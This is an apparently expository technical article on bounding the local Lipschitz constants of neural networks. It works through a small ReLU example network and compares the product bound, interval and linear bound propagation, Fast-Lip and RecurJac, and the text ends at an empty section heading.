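# Local Lipschitz bounds for neural networks from Jacobian bounds over an input region

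## Lipschitz constants, Jacobians and what a local bound guarantees

If a function has Lipschitz constant L, moving its input some distance from any starting point, in any direction, moves its output by at most L times that distance. For neural networks, the constant matters mostly because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. If the constant is small, a slight alteration cannot change the network's output much. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, name generalisation and fairness as further uses.

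With ‖·‖ for a norm, which measures the length of a vector, the condition reads

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs x and y.

The global Lipschitz constant is the smallest such L that works for every pair of possible inputs, and the local Lipschitz constant on a region is the smallest that works for every pair within that region. The region is usually a ball or box of radius ε around one input, such as all images in which each pixel differs by at most ε from the same pixel in a given image.

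Papers define the term "local Lipschitz constant" slightly differently. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) follows the definition above. *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) uses the term for any L that satisfies the inequality on the region, so a network has many local Lipschitz constants and the aim is to find a small one. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) warns mathematicians not to confuse either usage with "local Lipschitz continuity", which requires only that every point have some neighbourhood with a finite constant.

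An upper bound on the local constant holds for every pair of inputs in the region, including untested ones, but guarantees nothing about inputs outside it. If x₀ is the centre of the region and L is such a bound, every input in the region within ε of x₀ has an output within L · ε of f(x₀).

### Layered networks and induced norms

A network with n layers takes an input x, also written h₀. Layer i multiplies the previous layer's output by a weight matrix Wᵢ and adds a bias vector bᵢ, which gives zᵢ = Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ. It then applies an activation function σ to each entry, so that hᵢ = σ(zᵢ). The last layer has no activation, so the network's output is f(x) = zₙ. The entries of zᵢ are called pre-activations. In a ReLU network, σ(t) = max(0, t), so a neuron with a positive pre-activation is on and passes the value unchanged, while a neuron with a negative one is off and outputs zero. The description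 also fits convolutional networks because convolutions are linear, as Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) remark in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*.

The induced norm ‖A‖ of a matrix A is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector, the maximum of ‖Av‖ / ‖v‖ over all nonzero v. For a map f(x) = Ax + b, the bias cancels in f(x) − f(y) = A(x − y), so the Lipschitz constant of f is exactly ‖A‖.

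The ℓ∞ norm of a vector is its largest absolute entry, so a ball in this norm is a box. The induced norm of a matrix A is its largest row sum of absolute values. If every entry of a vector v lies between −1 and 1, then entry j of Av, which is the sum of A_jk · v_k over k, cannot exceed the sum of the absolute values in row j. It reaches that sum when each v_k is the sign of A_jk. All the numbers for the example network below use this norm.

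### The example network

The example network has one input x in the region [−1, 1], two hidden layers and one output. Layer 1 has weights (1, −1, 1) and biases (0, 2, 2). Layer 2 has weight rows (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −1), with biases −4.5 and 1.5. The output weights are (1, 1), with no bias.

The pre-activations of layer 1 are x, 2 − x and x + 2. On the region the last two stay between 1 and 3, so the ReLU leaves them alone, and the layer outputs max(0, x), 2 − x and x + 2. Layer 2 then computes

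- max(0, x) + (2 − x) + (x + 2) − 4.5 = max(0, x) − 0.5
- max(0, x) − (x + 2) + 1.5 = max(0, −x) − 0.5

where the second line uses max(0, x) − x = max(0, −x). At most one of these is positive at any x. Applying the ReLU to each and adding gives

f(x) = max(0, |x| − 0.5).

The function is flat between −0.5 and 0.5 and rises with slope 1 on either side, so its local Lipschitz constant on [−1, 1] is 1. The global constant is 2, because for x above 2 the second neuron of layer 1 switches off, its −x no longer cancels the +x of the third, and the slope doubles. Since f(0) = 0, a local bound of 1 guarantees that the output stays within 1 of zero on [−1, 1]. The output never exceeds 0.5 there, so even the exact local constant can give a loose bound on the output.

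### Where the uncertainty in the Jacobian sits

The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. For a layered network the chain rule gives it as a product:

J(x) = Wₙ · Dₙ₋₁(x) · Wₙ₋₁ ⋯ W₂ · D₁(x) · W₁

Each Dᵢ(x) is a diagonal matrix of the activation derivatives σ′ at the pre-activations of layer i. In a ReLU network, these derivatives are 1 for active neurons and 0 for inactive ones. The weights do not depend on x, so all the uncertainty about J over a region comes from the diagonal matrices. Zhang and colleagues build their algorithm on this observation.

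Part of that uncertainty disappears once pre-activation bounds are available, meaning guaranteed lower and upper limits on each pre-activation over the region. If the lower limit is above zero, the neuron is on everywhere in the region and its diagonal entry is 1. If the upper limit is below zero, the entry is 0. Such neurons are stable. A neuron whose limits straddle zero is unstable, and all one knows of its entry is that it lies between 0 and 1. (A sigmoid neuron keeps some uncertainty whatever its sign, because its derivative varies continuously with the pre-activation.)

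In the example, the second and third neurons of layer 1 are stable. The other three are unstable. Write s for the diagonal entry of the first neuron of layer 1, and p and q for the two entries of layer 2. Multiplying out the product gives

J = p · s − q · (1 − s).

Three unstable neurons allow eight activation patterns, that is, records of which neurons are on and which are off. Only four of them occur:

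| Input x | s | p | q | Output | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −x − 0.5 | −1 |
| −0.5 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | x − 0.5 | 1 |

### The constant as the largest Jacobian norm

On a convex region, one that contains the straight segment between any two of its points, the local Lipschitz constant equals the largest value of ‖J(x)‖ over the region (strictly the supremum, since the maximum may occur at a kink, where J is undefined). For any inputs x and y in the region, f(y) − f(x) is the integral of J · (y − x) along the segment from x to y. The norm of the integrand is at most the largest ‖J‖ times ‖y − x‖, so the constant is at most the largest ‖J‖. The constant is also at least this large, because at a point where ‖J‖ is close to its largest value, a short enough step in the direction that J stretches most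 makes the ratio of output change to input change arbitrarily close to ‖J‖.

ReLU networks require an extra step, because a segment can run along a kink, where J does not exist. Jordan and Dimakis use Rademacher's theorem, by which a Lipschitz function is differentiable except on a set of zero volume. They show that the directional derivatives at a kink, taken along unit vectors, cannot exceed the largest norm of J at nearby differentiable points.

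Their theorem requires only that the region be open. This condition is too weak, because the proof integrates along the segment between two points, and that segment must stay inside the region. A counterexample appears in a paper on a different subject, *Continuum Limit of Lipschitz Learning on Graphs* (Roith and Bungert, 2020). The region is the open square with both coordinates between −1 and 1, with the lower-right quarter removed. In the simplest case, the function equals the first coordinate in the upper-right quarter, the second coordinate in the lower-left, and zero in the upper-left. Its gradient never has length above 1. Between a point just above (0.5, 0) and a point just left of (0, −0.5), the function changes by about 1 over a straight-line distance of about 0.71. The ratio is about √2, which is also the function's true Lipschitz constant. The shortest path inside the region goes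 around the corner and has length about 1, so a gradient of length 1 is enough to produce the whole change. The methods for bounding networks avoid this problem because they use balls and boxes, which are convex, but a region made by joining separate pieces could have it.

The equality makes Jacobian bounds useful because it replaces a question about pairs of inputs with one about single inputs. If an algorithm has found lower and upper bounds on every entry of J over the region, and the matrix M contains the larger absolute value of each pair of bounds, then ‖J(x)‖ ≤ ‖M‖ for every x in the region. So ‖M‖ is an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant. This bound can be loose because different entries of J may reach their extremes at different inputs, while M combines those extremes as if they occurred at the same input.

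### Kinks and the Clarke Jacobian

At a kink, the Clarke Jacobian replaces the ordinary one. The Clarke Jacobian at x is the convex hull (the set of all weighted averages) of the limits of Jacobians along sequences of differentiable points that converge to x. For the ReLU itself, it is {0} at negative inputs, {1} at positive inputs and the interval [0, 1] at zero. For the example network, it is also [0, 1] at x = 0.5, where the slope changes from 0 to 1. At x = 0, a neuron switches but the output is flat on both sides, so the set is {0}.

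Averaging the limiting Jacobians never raises the largest norm, because a norm is convex and reaches its maximum over their convex hull at one of the limits. *LipBaB* (2021) can therefore leave non-differentiable points out of the computation.

The chain rule can give the wrong derivative where a ReLU is not differentiable. Jordan and Dimakis give the example 2x − σ(x) + σ(−x), which equals x and so has derivative 1 everywhere. At x = 0 neither ReLU is differentiable. The software library PyTorch sets σ′(0) = 0 by convention and returns a derivative of 2. If each σ′(0) may independently be any number in [0, 1], the chain rule yields every value from 0 to 2, because it does not account for the fact that one neuron always switches on as the other switches off.

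This error does not invalidate an upper bound. Every limit of nearby Jacobians corresponds to some choice of zeros and ones on the diagonals, so the set of matrices that the chain rule gives over all such choices contains every limit. The largest norm over this set is therefore at least the true constant. The bound may be loose, for example 2 for a function whose constant is 1.

Jordan and Dimakis also show when the excess vanishes. Each neuron in a network with d inputs has a set of inputs at which its pre-activation is exactly zero, typically a bent sheet of dimension d − 1. The network is in general position if any k of these sheets meet only in pieces of dimension d − k. In that case, the chain-rule set equals the Clarke Jacobian at every input. The weights that violate the condition have measure zero among all possible weights. The example network satisfies it, since no two of its neurons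 switch at the same x. Hand-built networks can violate it. For example, to handle max-pooling, Zhang and colleagues rewrite max(a, b) as σ(a − b) + σ(b) − σ(−b), in which the last two neurons both switch at b = 0.

### Sound bounds and sampled estimates

An upper bound is sound if it is never below the true value. A sound bound may be far too large, but no pair of inputs in the region can violate it.

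Sampling does not give a guaranteed upper bound. One can evaluate the Jacobian at many random inputs and keep the largest norm, or try many pairs of inputs and keep the largest ratio, but either result is at most the true constant. Splittgerber uses sampled Jacobians as a lower bound that takes little compute. With automatic differentiation, one should check that no neuron sits exactly at zero, because the computed derivative can be wrong there. For example, it can be 2 at x = 0 for the function 2x − σ(x) + σ(−x), which equals x and so has a constant of 1. In the example network, half of the region is flat, so ten random inputs have about one chance in a thousand of all landing there and giving an estimate of 0. In a network with hundreds of input dimensions, the steep part may take up a far smaller share of the region, which would make it easier for samples to miss.

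The errors are large in practice. Jordan and Dimakis compared several estimators with the exact constant on small networks that tell handwritten 1s from 7s, over boxes of radius 0.1. Random sampling underestimated the constant by 42%. CLEVER extrapolates from samples using extreme value theory. Its estimate was 37% too low on the same networks and 28% too high on networks trained on synthetic data, so its output is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

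Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard for the Euclidean norm. Jordan and Dimakis showed that for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation within a factor that grows almost linearly with the size of the network. Their result assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about the hardness of logic problems. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reports both results as the theoretical limits. Exact methods that branch over activation patterns still work on small networks. A fast and sound method has to be very loose on some networks, so the practical question is how loose it is on the networks people train.

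### The product bound

The oldest sound bound needs only the weights. Induced norms satisfy ‖AB‖ ≤ ‖A‖ · ‖B‖, because B stretches a vector by at most ‖B‖ and A then stretches the result by at most ‖A‖. The diagonal matrices of a ReLU network contain only numbers between 0 and 1, so their norms are at most 1. Applying both facts to the Jacobian gives

‖J(x)‖ ≤ ‖Wₙ‖ · ‖Wₙ₋₁‖ ⋯ ‖W₁‖ for every x.

The right-hand side does not depend on x or on any region, so it bounds the global constant and the local constant on every region. For other activation functions, the bound is also multiplied, for each hidden layer, by the largest slope of that layer's activation.

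In the example, the largest row sums are 1 for layer 1, 3 for layer 2 and 2 for the output layer. The product bound is therefore 2 × 3 × 1 = 6, while the true constant on [−1, 1] is 1. The bound is too large because multiplying norms discards the signs of the weights and the activation pattern. The factor 3 would require the three neurons of layer 1 to rise together, but the second falls whenever the third rises, and their contributions to the first neuron of layer 2 cancel. The factor 2 would require both neurons of layer 2 to move the output in the same direction at full strength, but at most one of them is active at any x in the region.

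The product bound is no tighter for larger networks. In Jordan and Dimakis's comparison, a version of the bound converted between norms was 213% too high on the digit networks and 997% too high on the synthetic ones.

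## Why a bound over a small region is smaller than a global one

Shrinking the region lowers the computed bound in two ways. A smaller region contains fewer pairs of inputs, so the true Lipschitz constant falls or stays the same. A smaller region also gives an algorithm more information about the Jacobian, so the computed upper bound is closer to the true constant.

An exact method measures how much the true Lipschitz constant falls, without the looseness of a bound. For a small network trained on bike-sharing data, Splittgerber found a constant of 4.23 globally and 3.32 when every input coordinate lies between −0.1 and 0.1, a drop of about a fifth. The computing time fell from six minutes to 5.1 seconds because far fewer of the network's linear pieces meet the small region.

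### How a small region fixes the derivatives

In a smaller region, each pre-activation varies less, so more neurons are stable. A ReLU neuron whose pre-activation is 3 at the centre is stable if no input in the region changes it by more than 2, but unstable if some input lowers it by 4. Each neuron that becomes stable halves the number of activation patterns that a bound may have to cover, which removes worst cases that no input in the region can produce.

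If no pre-activation is exactly zero at an input, then every neuron is stable over a small enough region around that input. The Jacobian is constant over this region, so the bound is the norm of the Jacobian, which is the exact local Lipschitz constant.

The derivative of a smooth activation varies even within a small region, but over a narrower range than it does globally. The slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, but if the pre-activation stays between 1 and 2, the slope stays between 0.07 and 0.42. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) replaces the global slope range with the local one in recurrent networks, and takes the limits on the inputs from the normalisation that such networks commonly apply to their data. If the pre-activation range contains zero, the slope is largest at zero and smallest at whichever end of the range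 is further from zero. Zhang and colleagues use this rule for all sigmoid-shaped activations.

All of this depends on how tight the pre-activation bounds are. If they are too wide, a neuron that is always off over the region counts as unstable, and the Jacobian bound has to allow for it being on.

### Pre-activation bounds from intervals

The cheapest way to get them is to pass intervals through the network from the input onwards. Suppose the outputs h of one layer lie between l and u, entry by entry. Split the next weight matrix W into its positive entries W₊ and its negative entries W₋, with zeros elsewhere. The next pre-activations z = Wh + b then satisfy

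W₊l + W₋u + b ≤ z ≤ W₊u + W₋l + b.

The upper limit uses the largest value of each input with a positive weight and the smallest value of each input with a negative weight. The ReLU then turns an interval from l to u into one from max(0, l) to max(0, u), and the calculation repeats at the next layer.

For the example network on the region [−0.4, 0.4], the pre-activations of layer 1 are x, between −0.4 and 0.4, and 2 − x and x + 2, both between 1.6 and 2.4. Only the first neuron is unstable, and its output lies between 0 and 0.4. In layer 2, the upper limits are

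- first neuron: 0.4 + 2.4 + 2.4 − 4.5 = 0.7
- second neuron: 0.4 − 1.6 + 1.5 = 0.3

The lower limits are −1.3 and −0.9, so both neurons count as unstable, but both pre-activations stay between −0.5 and −0.1. Reaching 0.7 would require both 2 − x and x + 2 to equal 2.4, which means x = −0.4 and x = 0.4 at the same time. Interval arithmetic does not account for the two quantities depending on the same x. It proves that both neurons are off only when the region is narrower than [−1/6, 1/6].

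### Pre-activation bounds from linear relaxation

Linear bound propagation keeps that record by carrying linear functions instead of constants. Weights and biases are already linear, so only the unstable ReLUs need an approximation. For a neuron whose pre-activation z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, Shi and colleagues give the two lines as

- upper line: σ(z) ≤ u · (z − l) / (u − l)
- lower line: σ(z) ≥ s · z, for any fixed slope s between 0 and 1

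The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), and lies above the graph because the ReLU is convex. The lower line passes through the origin and lies below the graph for every permitted s. A stable neuron needs no approximation, since its output is exactly z or 0.

To bound a pre-activation from above, the algorithm writes it as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. It then replaces each output that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each one that has a negative weight with its lower line. This gives a linear function of the previous layer's pre-activations, which are weighted sums of the outputs one layer further back. Repeating the replacement down to the input leaves an expression a · x + c. The largest value of this expression over a box of radius ε around x₀ is a · x₀ + ε‖a‖₁ + c, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.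 The lines for each layer depend on that layer's limits l and u, so the algorithm bounds layer 1 first, then layer 2, and so on.

In the example, the only unstable neuron of layer 1 has l = −0.4 and u = 0.4. Its upper line is 0.5x + 0.2. Substituting it into the two pre-activations of layer 2 gives

- first neuron: (0.5x + 0.2) + (2 − x) + (x + 2) − 4.5 = 0.5x − 0.3, at most −0.1
- second neuron: (0.5x + 0.2) − (x + 2) + 1.5 = −0.5x − 0.3, at most −0.1

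The −x and +x now cancel before any worst-case bound is applied. Both neurons are off over the whole region, so p = q = 0 in the example's Jacobian, J = p · s − q · (1 − s), where s here is the diagonal entry of the first neuron in layer 1. J and the local Lipschitz constant are therefore both 0, although that first neuron is still unstable. The product bound for the same network is 6.

The upper limit of −0.1 is exact in this case because both pre-activations peak at an end of the region, where the upper line touches the ReLU. The lower limits depend on the slope chosen for the lower line. A slope of 0 gives −0.5 for the first neuron of layer 2 and −0.9 for the second, while a slope of 1 gives −0.9 for the first and −0.5 for the second, so no single slope is best for both. Any slope between 0 and 1 is sound, so an algorithm can search for the one that gives the tightest final bound.

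### How the bounds grow with the radius

Shi and colleagues measured the effect of the radius on a three-layer ReLU network with 64 neurons in each hidden layer. They trained it on synthetic data with 16 input dimensions and bounded its ℓ∞ constant over boxes of growing radius ε:

| Method | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | 15.49 | 15.71 | timed out | timed out |
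| Linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound | 15.49 | 15.82 | 16.30 | 32.70 |
| Linear bound propagation | 15.49 | 16.00 | 17.45 | 40.34 |
| RecurJac | 15.49 | 16.17 | 20.25 | 65.28 |
| LipSDP (global) | 27.27 | 27.27 | 27.27 | 27.27 |
| Product bound (global) | 33.02 | 33.02 | 33.02 | 33.02 |

RecurJac and linear bound propagation, which later sections explain, both bound the Jacobian over the region. LipSDP is a global method in this comparison. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes how it treats the activation functions as constraints in a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem over matrices. LipSDP works in the Euclidean norm, so Shi and colleagues multiplied its result by √16 = 4 to get a valid ℓ∞ bound. They give the converted figures for reference only, since LipSDP was not designed for the ℓ∞ norm.

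At ε = 0.01, every local method matches the exact value, which is less than half the product bound. At ε = 0.2, RecurJac and plain linear propagation both give bounds above the product bound. Branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into cases, gets just below the product bound after a minute of computing, but its bound is still larger than LipSDP's.

The true constant must grow much more slowly than these bounds. At ε = 0.2 it is at least 15.71, because the region contains the one at ε = 0.05. It is at most 27.27, because the LipSDP bound holds for all inputs. RecurJac's bound is therefore at least 2.4 times the true constant, and at least three quarters of its rise from 15.49 comes from looseness in the bound. The exact solver does not narrow this range, because its best upper bound was 244.47 when it ran out of time after 1,000 seconds.

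The looseness compounds from layer to layer. A larger box widens the pre-activation bounds of layer 1 and leaves more of its neurons unstable. The gap between each unstable neuron's two bounding lines widens the bounds of layer 2, so more neurons become unstable there too. The Jacobian bound must account for all these unstable neurons, largely as if they switched independently.

Jordan and Dimakis found the same reversal between local and global methods. On their digit networks, over boxes of radius 0.1, bounds from the local method Fast-Lip were 63% too high on average, and those from the global method LipSDP were 114% too high. On the synthetic networks, where the region was the whole unit hypercube, Fast-Lip's bounds were 388% too high and LipSDP's only 39%. This comparison isolates the effect of region size less well than the radius sweep does, because the networks also differ.

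### Why a global bound can win

A Jacobian bound from intervals never exceeds the product bound if the product bound multiplies largest row sums, as it did for the example network. Every diagonal entry lies between 0 and 1, so the interval bound on an entry of J is at most the corresponding entry of |Wₙ| ⋯ |W₁|, where |Wᵢ| is Wᵢ with each entry replaced by its absolute value. The largest row sum of that product is at most the product of the matrices' largest row sums, which is the product bound. RecurJac refines the interval calculation, so its bound should not exceed the product bound either.

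The figure of 33.02 therefore probably comes from a different norm. Shi and colleagues say only that they multiply the layers' induced norms. Jordan and Dimakis, whose synthetic experiments they follow, multiply the layers' operator norms and then scale by √d, where d is the number of inputs. This is the right conversion for Euclidean norms. The Euclidean norm of a weight matrix depends on the signs of its entries, while row sums use only their absolute values, so the converted product can be smaller than a bound built from separate entries.

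Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, and both weight matrices have rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons are unstable, with diagonal entries p and q between 0 and 1, so the Jacobian has rows (p + q, p − q) and (p − q, p + q). Interval bounds give 0 to 2 for p + q and −1 to 1 for p − q, so the largest row sum of absolute values is 3. Each weight matrix has Euclidean norm √2, and converting to the row-sum norm multiplies the bound by another √2, so the converted product bound is √2 × √2 × √2, or about 2.83. The interval bound is larger than this, though smaller than the row-sum product, which is 4. If the region allows every combination of p and q, the true constant is 2, because |p + q| + |p − q| is twice the larger of p and q.

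The interval bounds on the entries are as tight as possible here, so all of the excess comes from combining their extremes. The Euclidean product avoids that loss but does not depend on the region. Neither method is always better, but both bounds are sound, so the smaller one can be used. The product bound takes almost no time to compute, so it is worth checking.

### Where the curves level off

A Jacobian bound stops growing once the region is large enough. When every ReLU neuron is unstable, each diagonal entry already ranges from 0 to 1, and a larger region cannot widen that range. Zhang and colleagues plotted this for several networks trained on images of handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The networks had 5 to 10 layers and used ReLU, leaky ReLU or tanh activations. For each dataset, they picked one image at random and bounded the Lipschitz constant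 over ℓ∞ boxes of increasing radius around it.

At small radii, RecurJac's bounds were far below Fast-Lip's, sometimes by a few orders of magnitude. At large radii, the bounds leveled off at a value corresponding to the worst-case activation pattern. This value is a global bound because it allows for every activation pattern. Zhang and colleagues report that it is still orders of magnitude below the product of the weight matrices' induced norms.

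This is consistent with the radius sweep if the two papers used different norms for the product, as the arithmetic suggests. In practice, a region can be called small for a given network and method while the curve is still well below its plateau. Shi and colleagues likewise warn that a bound over too large a region is effectively no longer local.

### Deleting neurons that stay constant

Pre-activation bounds can also tighten the product bound. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses them to find neurons whose output is constant over the region. Such a neuron passes on no change, so the method deletes its row from the weight matrix before it and its column from the matrix after it, then multiplies the Euclidean norms of the smaller matrices.

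The result never exceeds the ordinary product bound, because deleting rows or columns from a matrix cannot increase the most it can stretch a vector. Deleting a column is the same as allowing only input vectors with a zero in that position, and deleting a row drops one entry of the output.

With plain ReLUs, only neurons that are always off can be deleted. An always-on neuron has a constant derivative, which a Jacobian bound can use, but its output still varies. In the example network on [−0.2, 0.2], interval bounds prove that the second neuron of layer 2 is always off but leave the first unstable. Deleting the second neuron reduces the row-sum product from 6 to 1 × 3 × 1 = 3, although the true Lipschitz constant on this region is 0. On [−1, 1], no neuron is always off, so the bound stays at 6.

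Huang and colleagues make up for this by training the network to suit the bound. They cap each ReLU at a learned upper threshold, so that its output is constant above the threshold as well as below zero, and they add a loss term that encourages more neurons to stay constant. They also train the network to classify each image correctly after √2 · ε · L is added to the score of every wrong class, where L is the local bound at that image.

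Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a proof that no change of Euclidean length up to ε alters the class. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 36/255, an earlier training method called BCP, which relies on a global Lipschitz bound, reached 51.3%. Training the same architecture with the local bound reached 54.3% and raised accuracy on unaltered images from 65.7% to 70.7%. Applying the local bound to the already trained BCP network raised certified accuracy only to 51.8%.

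So most of the gain comes from training, and part of it may come from the capped activation and the extra loss term rather than from locality. The gain also varies by dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set with more classes, certified accuracy rose from 20.0% with BCP to 20.7% with the local bound. Adding the local bound to another training method, GloRo, left certified accuracy unchanged at 13.2%.

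The trained network had a tighter local bound than the BCP network even though it had more varying neurons, so the tighter bound did not come simply from switching off more neurons. Huang and colleagues conclude that training removes the rows and columns that contribute most to the norm and leaves the others to help with classification.

### What locality costs

Unlike a global bound, which is computed once per network, a local bound must be computed separately for each input. Zhang and colleagues report that the standard version of RecurJac takes 10.5 seconds per local bound on one processor core for their largest CIFAR-10 network. At that rate, the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set would take about 29 hours.

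Huang and colleagues compute each norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector points in the direction the matrix stretches most. For a global bound, the vector from one training step is a good starting point for the next, because the weights have barely changed. The reduced matrices differ from image to image, so the local method has to store a vector for every image and layer, which adds to the memory needed for training. With stored vectors, two iterations per step gave a certified accuracy of 54.3%. With random starting vectors, two iterations gave 0.5% and ten gave 51.6%.

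After training, they save time by trying faster tests first. The global bound certified 51.0% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Another 35.2% were misclassified under a standard attack, so no sound method could certify them. Only the remaining 13.8% needed a local bound, for which power iteration took 137 steps on average to converge in the second-to-last layer.

A local bound holds only within its region, however much computation is used to find it. The example network has a local constant of 0 on [−0.4, 0.4], but its output at x = 1 is 0.5. Someone who certifies a network around each test image must run the computation again to get a guarantee for a new image outside those regions.

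## Fast-Lip: interval bounds carried through the chain rule

Pre-activation bounds show which diagonal entries in the chain-rule product are fixed over a region and which may be anything from 0 to 1. The simplest way to then bound the Jacobian is to replace each unknown entry with an interval and multiply the matrices using interval arithmetic, as Fast-Lip does for ReLU networks. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Fast-Lip together with Fast-Lin, which bounds the network's output instead of its Jacobian.

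### Bounding a single entry

Fast-Lip first runs Fast-Lin to get pre-activation bounds. Fast-Lin is a version of linear bound propagation that gives the lower and upper lines of each unstable ReLU the same slope, u / (u − l). This saves time because the same matrix products can be used for both the upper and lower bounds.

Fast-Lip uses the bounds to sort the neurons in each layer into always on, always off and unstable. It then splits each diagonal matrix Dᵢ into a fixed part, with a 1 for every always-on neuron, and an uncertain part, with an unknown 0 or 1 for every unstable neuron. A neuron that is always off has a zero in both parts, so it contributes nothing to the Jacobian.

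In a network with two layers, the Jacobian is W₂D₁W₁. Take the entry for output j and input k. Each hidden neuron r provides one path between them, and the weight of that path is t_r = W₂[j, r] · W₁[r, k]. The entry is the sum of t_r over the neurons that are on. Let

- C be the sum of t_r over the neurons that are always on
- L be the sum of the negative t_r over the unstable neurons
- U be the sum of the positive t_r over the unstable neurons

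Then C + L ≤ J[j, k] ≤ C + U.

The upper limit corresponds to the activation pattern in which every unstable neuron with a positive path is on and all other unstable neurons are off. Zhang and colleagues give the same formula for any activation function whose derivative is never negative. For the upper limit, they multiply each positive t_r by the neuron's largest derivative in the region and each negative t_r by its smallest.

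So the signs of the path weights determine the worst pattern for one entry of the gradient. Finding the worst pattern for the whole gradient is much harder. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that maximising the sum of the absolute entries is NP-complete even with one hidden layer. Fast-Lip avoids this problem by bounding each entry separately, which makes the result somewhat looser.

### Adding layers and taking the norm

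For three layers, the Jacobian is W₃D₂Y, where Y = W₂D₁W₁ contains the derivatives of the second layer's pre-activations with respect to the input. The two-layer formula gives limits on each entry of Y, say αᵢ ≤ Y[i, k] ≤ βᵢ. Write wᵢ for the output weight W₃[j, i]. A second-layer neuron that is always on contributes wᵢ · Y[i, k], which is at most wᵢβᵢ if wᵢ is positive and at most wᵢαᵢ if wᵢ is negative. An unstable neuron may contribute nothing instead, so its maximum cannot be below zero. Adding these up gives

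upper limit on J[j, k] = Σ max(wᵢαᵢ, wᵢβᵢ) over always-on neurons + Σ max(0, wᵢαᵢ, wᵢβᵢ) over unstable neurons.

The lower limit has min in place of max. With more layers, the result becomes the new Y and the same step repeats.

The last step turns the entry bounds into a Lipschitz bound. For a network with one output and input changes measured in the ℓp norm, the local Lipschitz constant is the largest ℓq norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Let M_k be the larger absolute value of the two limits on entry k. Fast-Lip's bound, as *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* writes it, is

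L ≤ (Σ M_k^q)^(1/q), summed over the inputs k.

The bound is the sum of the M_k for ℓ∞ changes (q = 1) and the largest M_k for ℓ1 changes (q = ∞).

Weng and colleagues also describe a shortcut for two-layer networks that avoids bounding each gradient entry separately. It adds the norm of the gradient's fixed part to the norms of the unstable neurons' contributions, as if those contributions all pointed in the same direction. They expect this bound to be looser. It can never be tighter, because M_k is at most |C| plus the sum of the unstable |t_r|, and applying the triangle inequality to these sums gives the shortcut's bound.

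### The example network in both directions

The three-layer formula starts at the input. Matrix multiplication is associative, so an algorithm can also start at the output by bounding W₃D₂W₂ and then multiplying by D₁W₁. The two orders give the same result with exact numbers but may give different bounds with intervals.

The example network on [−1, 1] has three unstable neurons, whose diagonal entries are s in layer 1 and p and q in layer 2. Starting from the output, W₃D₂W₂ is the row (p + q, p, p − q), and the intervals for its entries are [0, 2], [0, 1] and [−1, 1]. The next step multiplies each entry by the state of the corresponding layer 1 neuron and by its input weight, which is 1, −1 or 1:

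- first neuron, unstable: [0, 2] · [0, 1] · 1 = [0, 2]
- second neuron, always on: [0, 1] · (−1) = [−1, 0]
- third neuron, always on: [−1, 1] · 1 = [−1, 1]

The sum is [−2, 3], so the Lipschitz bound is 3.

If we multiply starting from the input, W₂D₁W₁ has two entries, s − 1 + 1 = s, which lies in [0, 1], and s − 1, which lies in [−1, 0]. Multiplying them by p and q, each between 0 and 1, and adding gives [0, 1] + [−1, 0] = [−1, 1]. The bound is 1, which is the true constant.

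The second and third neurons of layer 1 are always on, and their input weights are −1 and 1. If the calculation starts from the input, their contributions to the first entry are exact numbers and cancel, but if it starts from the output, their coefficients p and p − q are already intervals, and interval subtraction cannot cancel the p they share.

On a smaller region, the order may not matter. For boxes [−r, r] with r up to 0.5, Fast-Lin proves that both neurons of layer 2 are off, so both orders give 0. With the looser pre-activation bounds from plain intervals, the two orders still give 3 and 1 at r = 0.4.

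Starting from the output is sometimes tighter. Reversing the order of the layers and transposing the weight matrices gives a network whose Jacobian is the same expression in s, p and q, if the biases leave the corresponding neurons unstable. On that network, starting from the output gives [−1, 1] and starting from the input gives [−2, 3]. Both results are sound, so an algorithm with enough compute can run both orders and keep the smaller bound.

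Usually it cannot, because the two orders take such different amounts of computation. The partial product has one row per output when the multiplication starts from the output, and one column per input when it starts from the input. To compare two classes, Fast-Lip replaces the last weight matrix with the difference between two of its rows, so the network has a single output. A handwritten-digit image from the MNIST dataset has 784 pixels. With hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, the partial product is therefore one row of 1,024 intervals when starting from the output, and a 1,024 × 784 matrix of intervals when starting from the input. Each hidden-to-hidden step takes about 784 times as many multiplications from the input side.

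The pseudocode for Fast-Lip starts at the input, but Weng and colleagues recommend starting at the output, as backpropagation does, to speed it up. They discuss how the order affects the amount of computation but not how it might affect the bound. Zhang and colleagues offer both orders for RecurJac, their refinement of Fast-Lip, and report that starting at the input typically gives slightly tighter bounds but can be much slower.

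### Two sources of looseness

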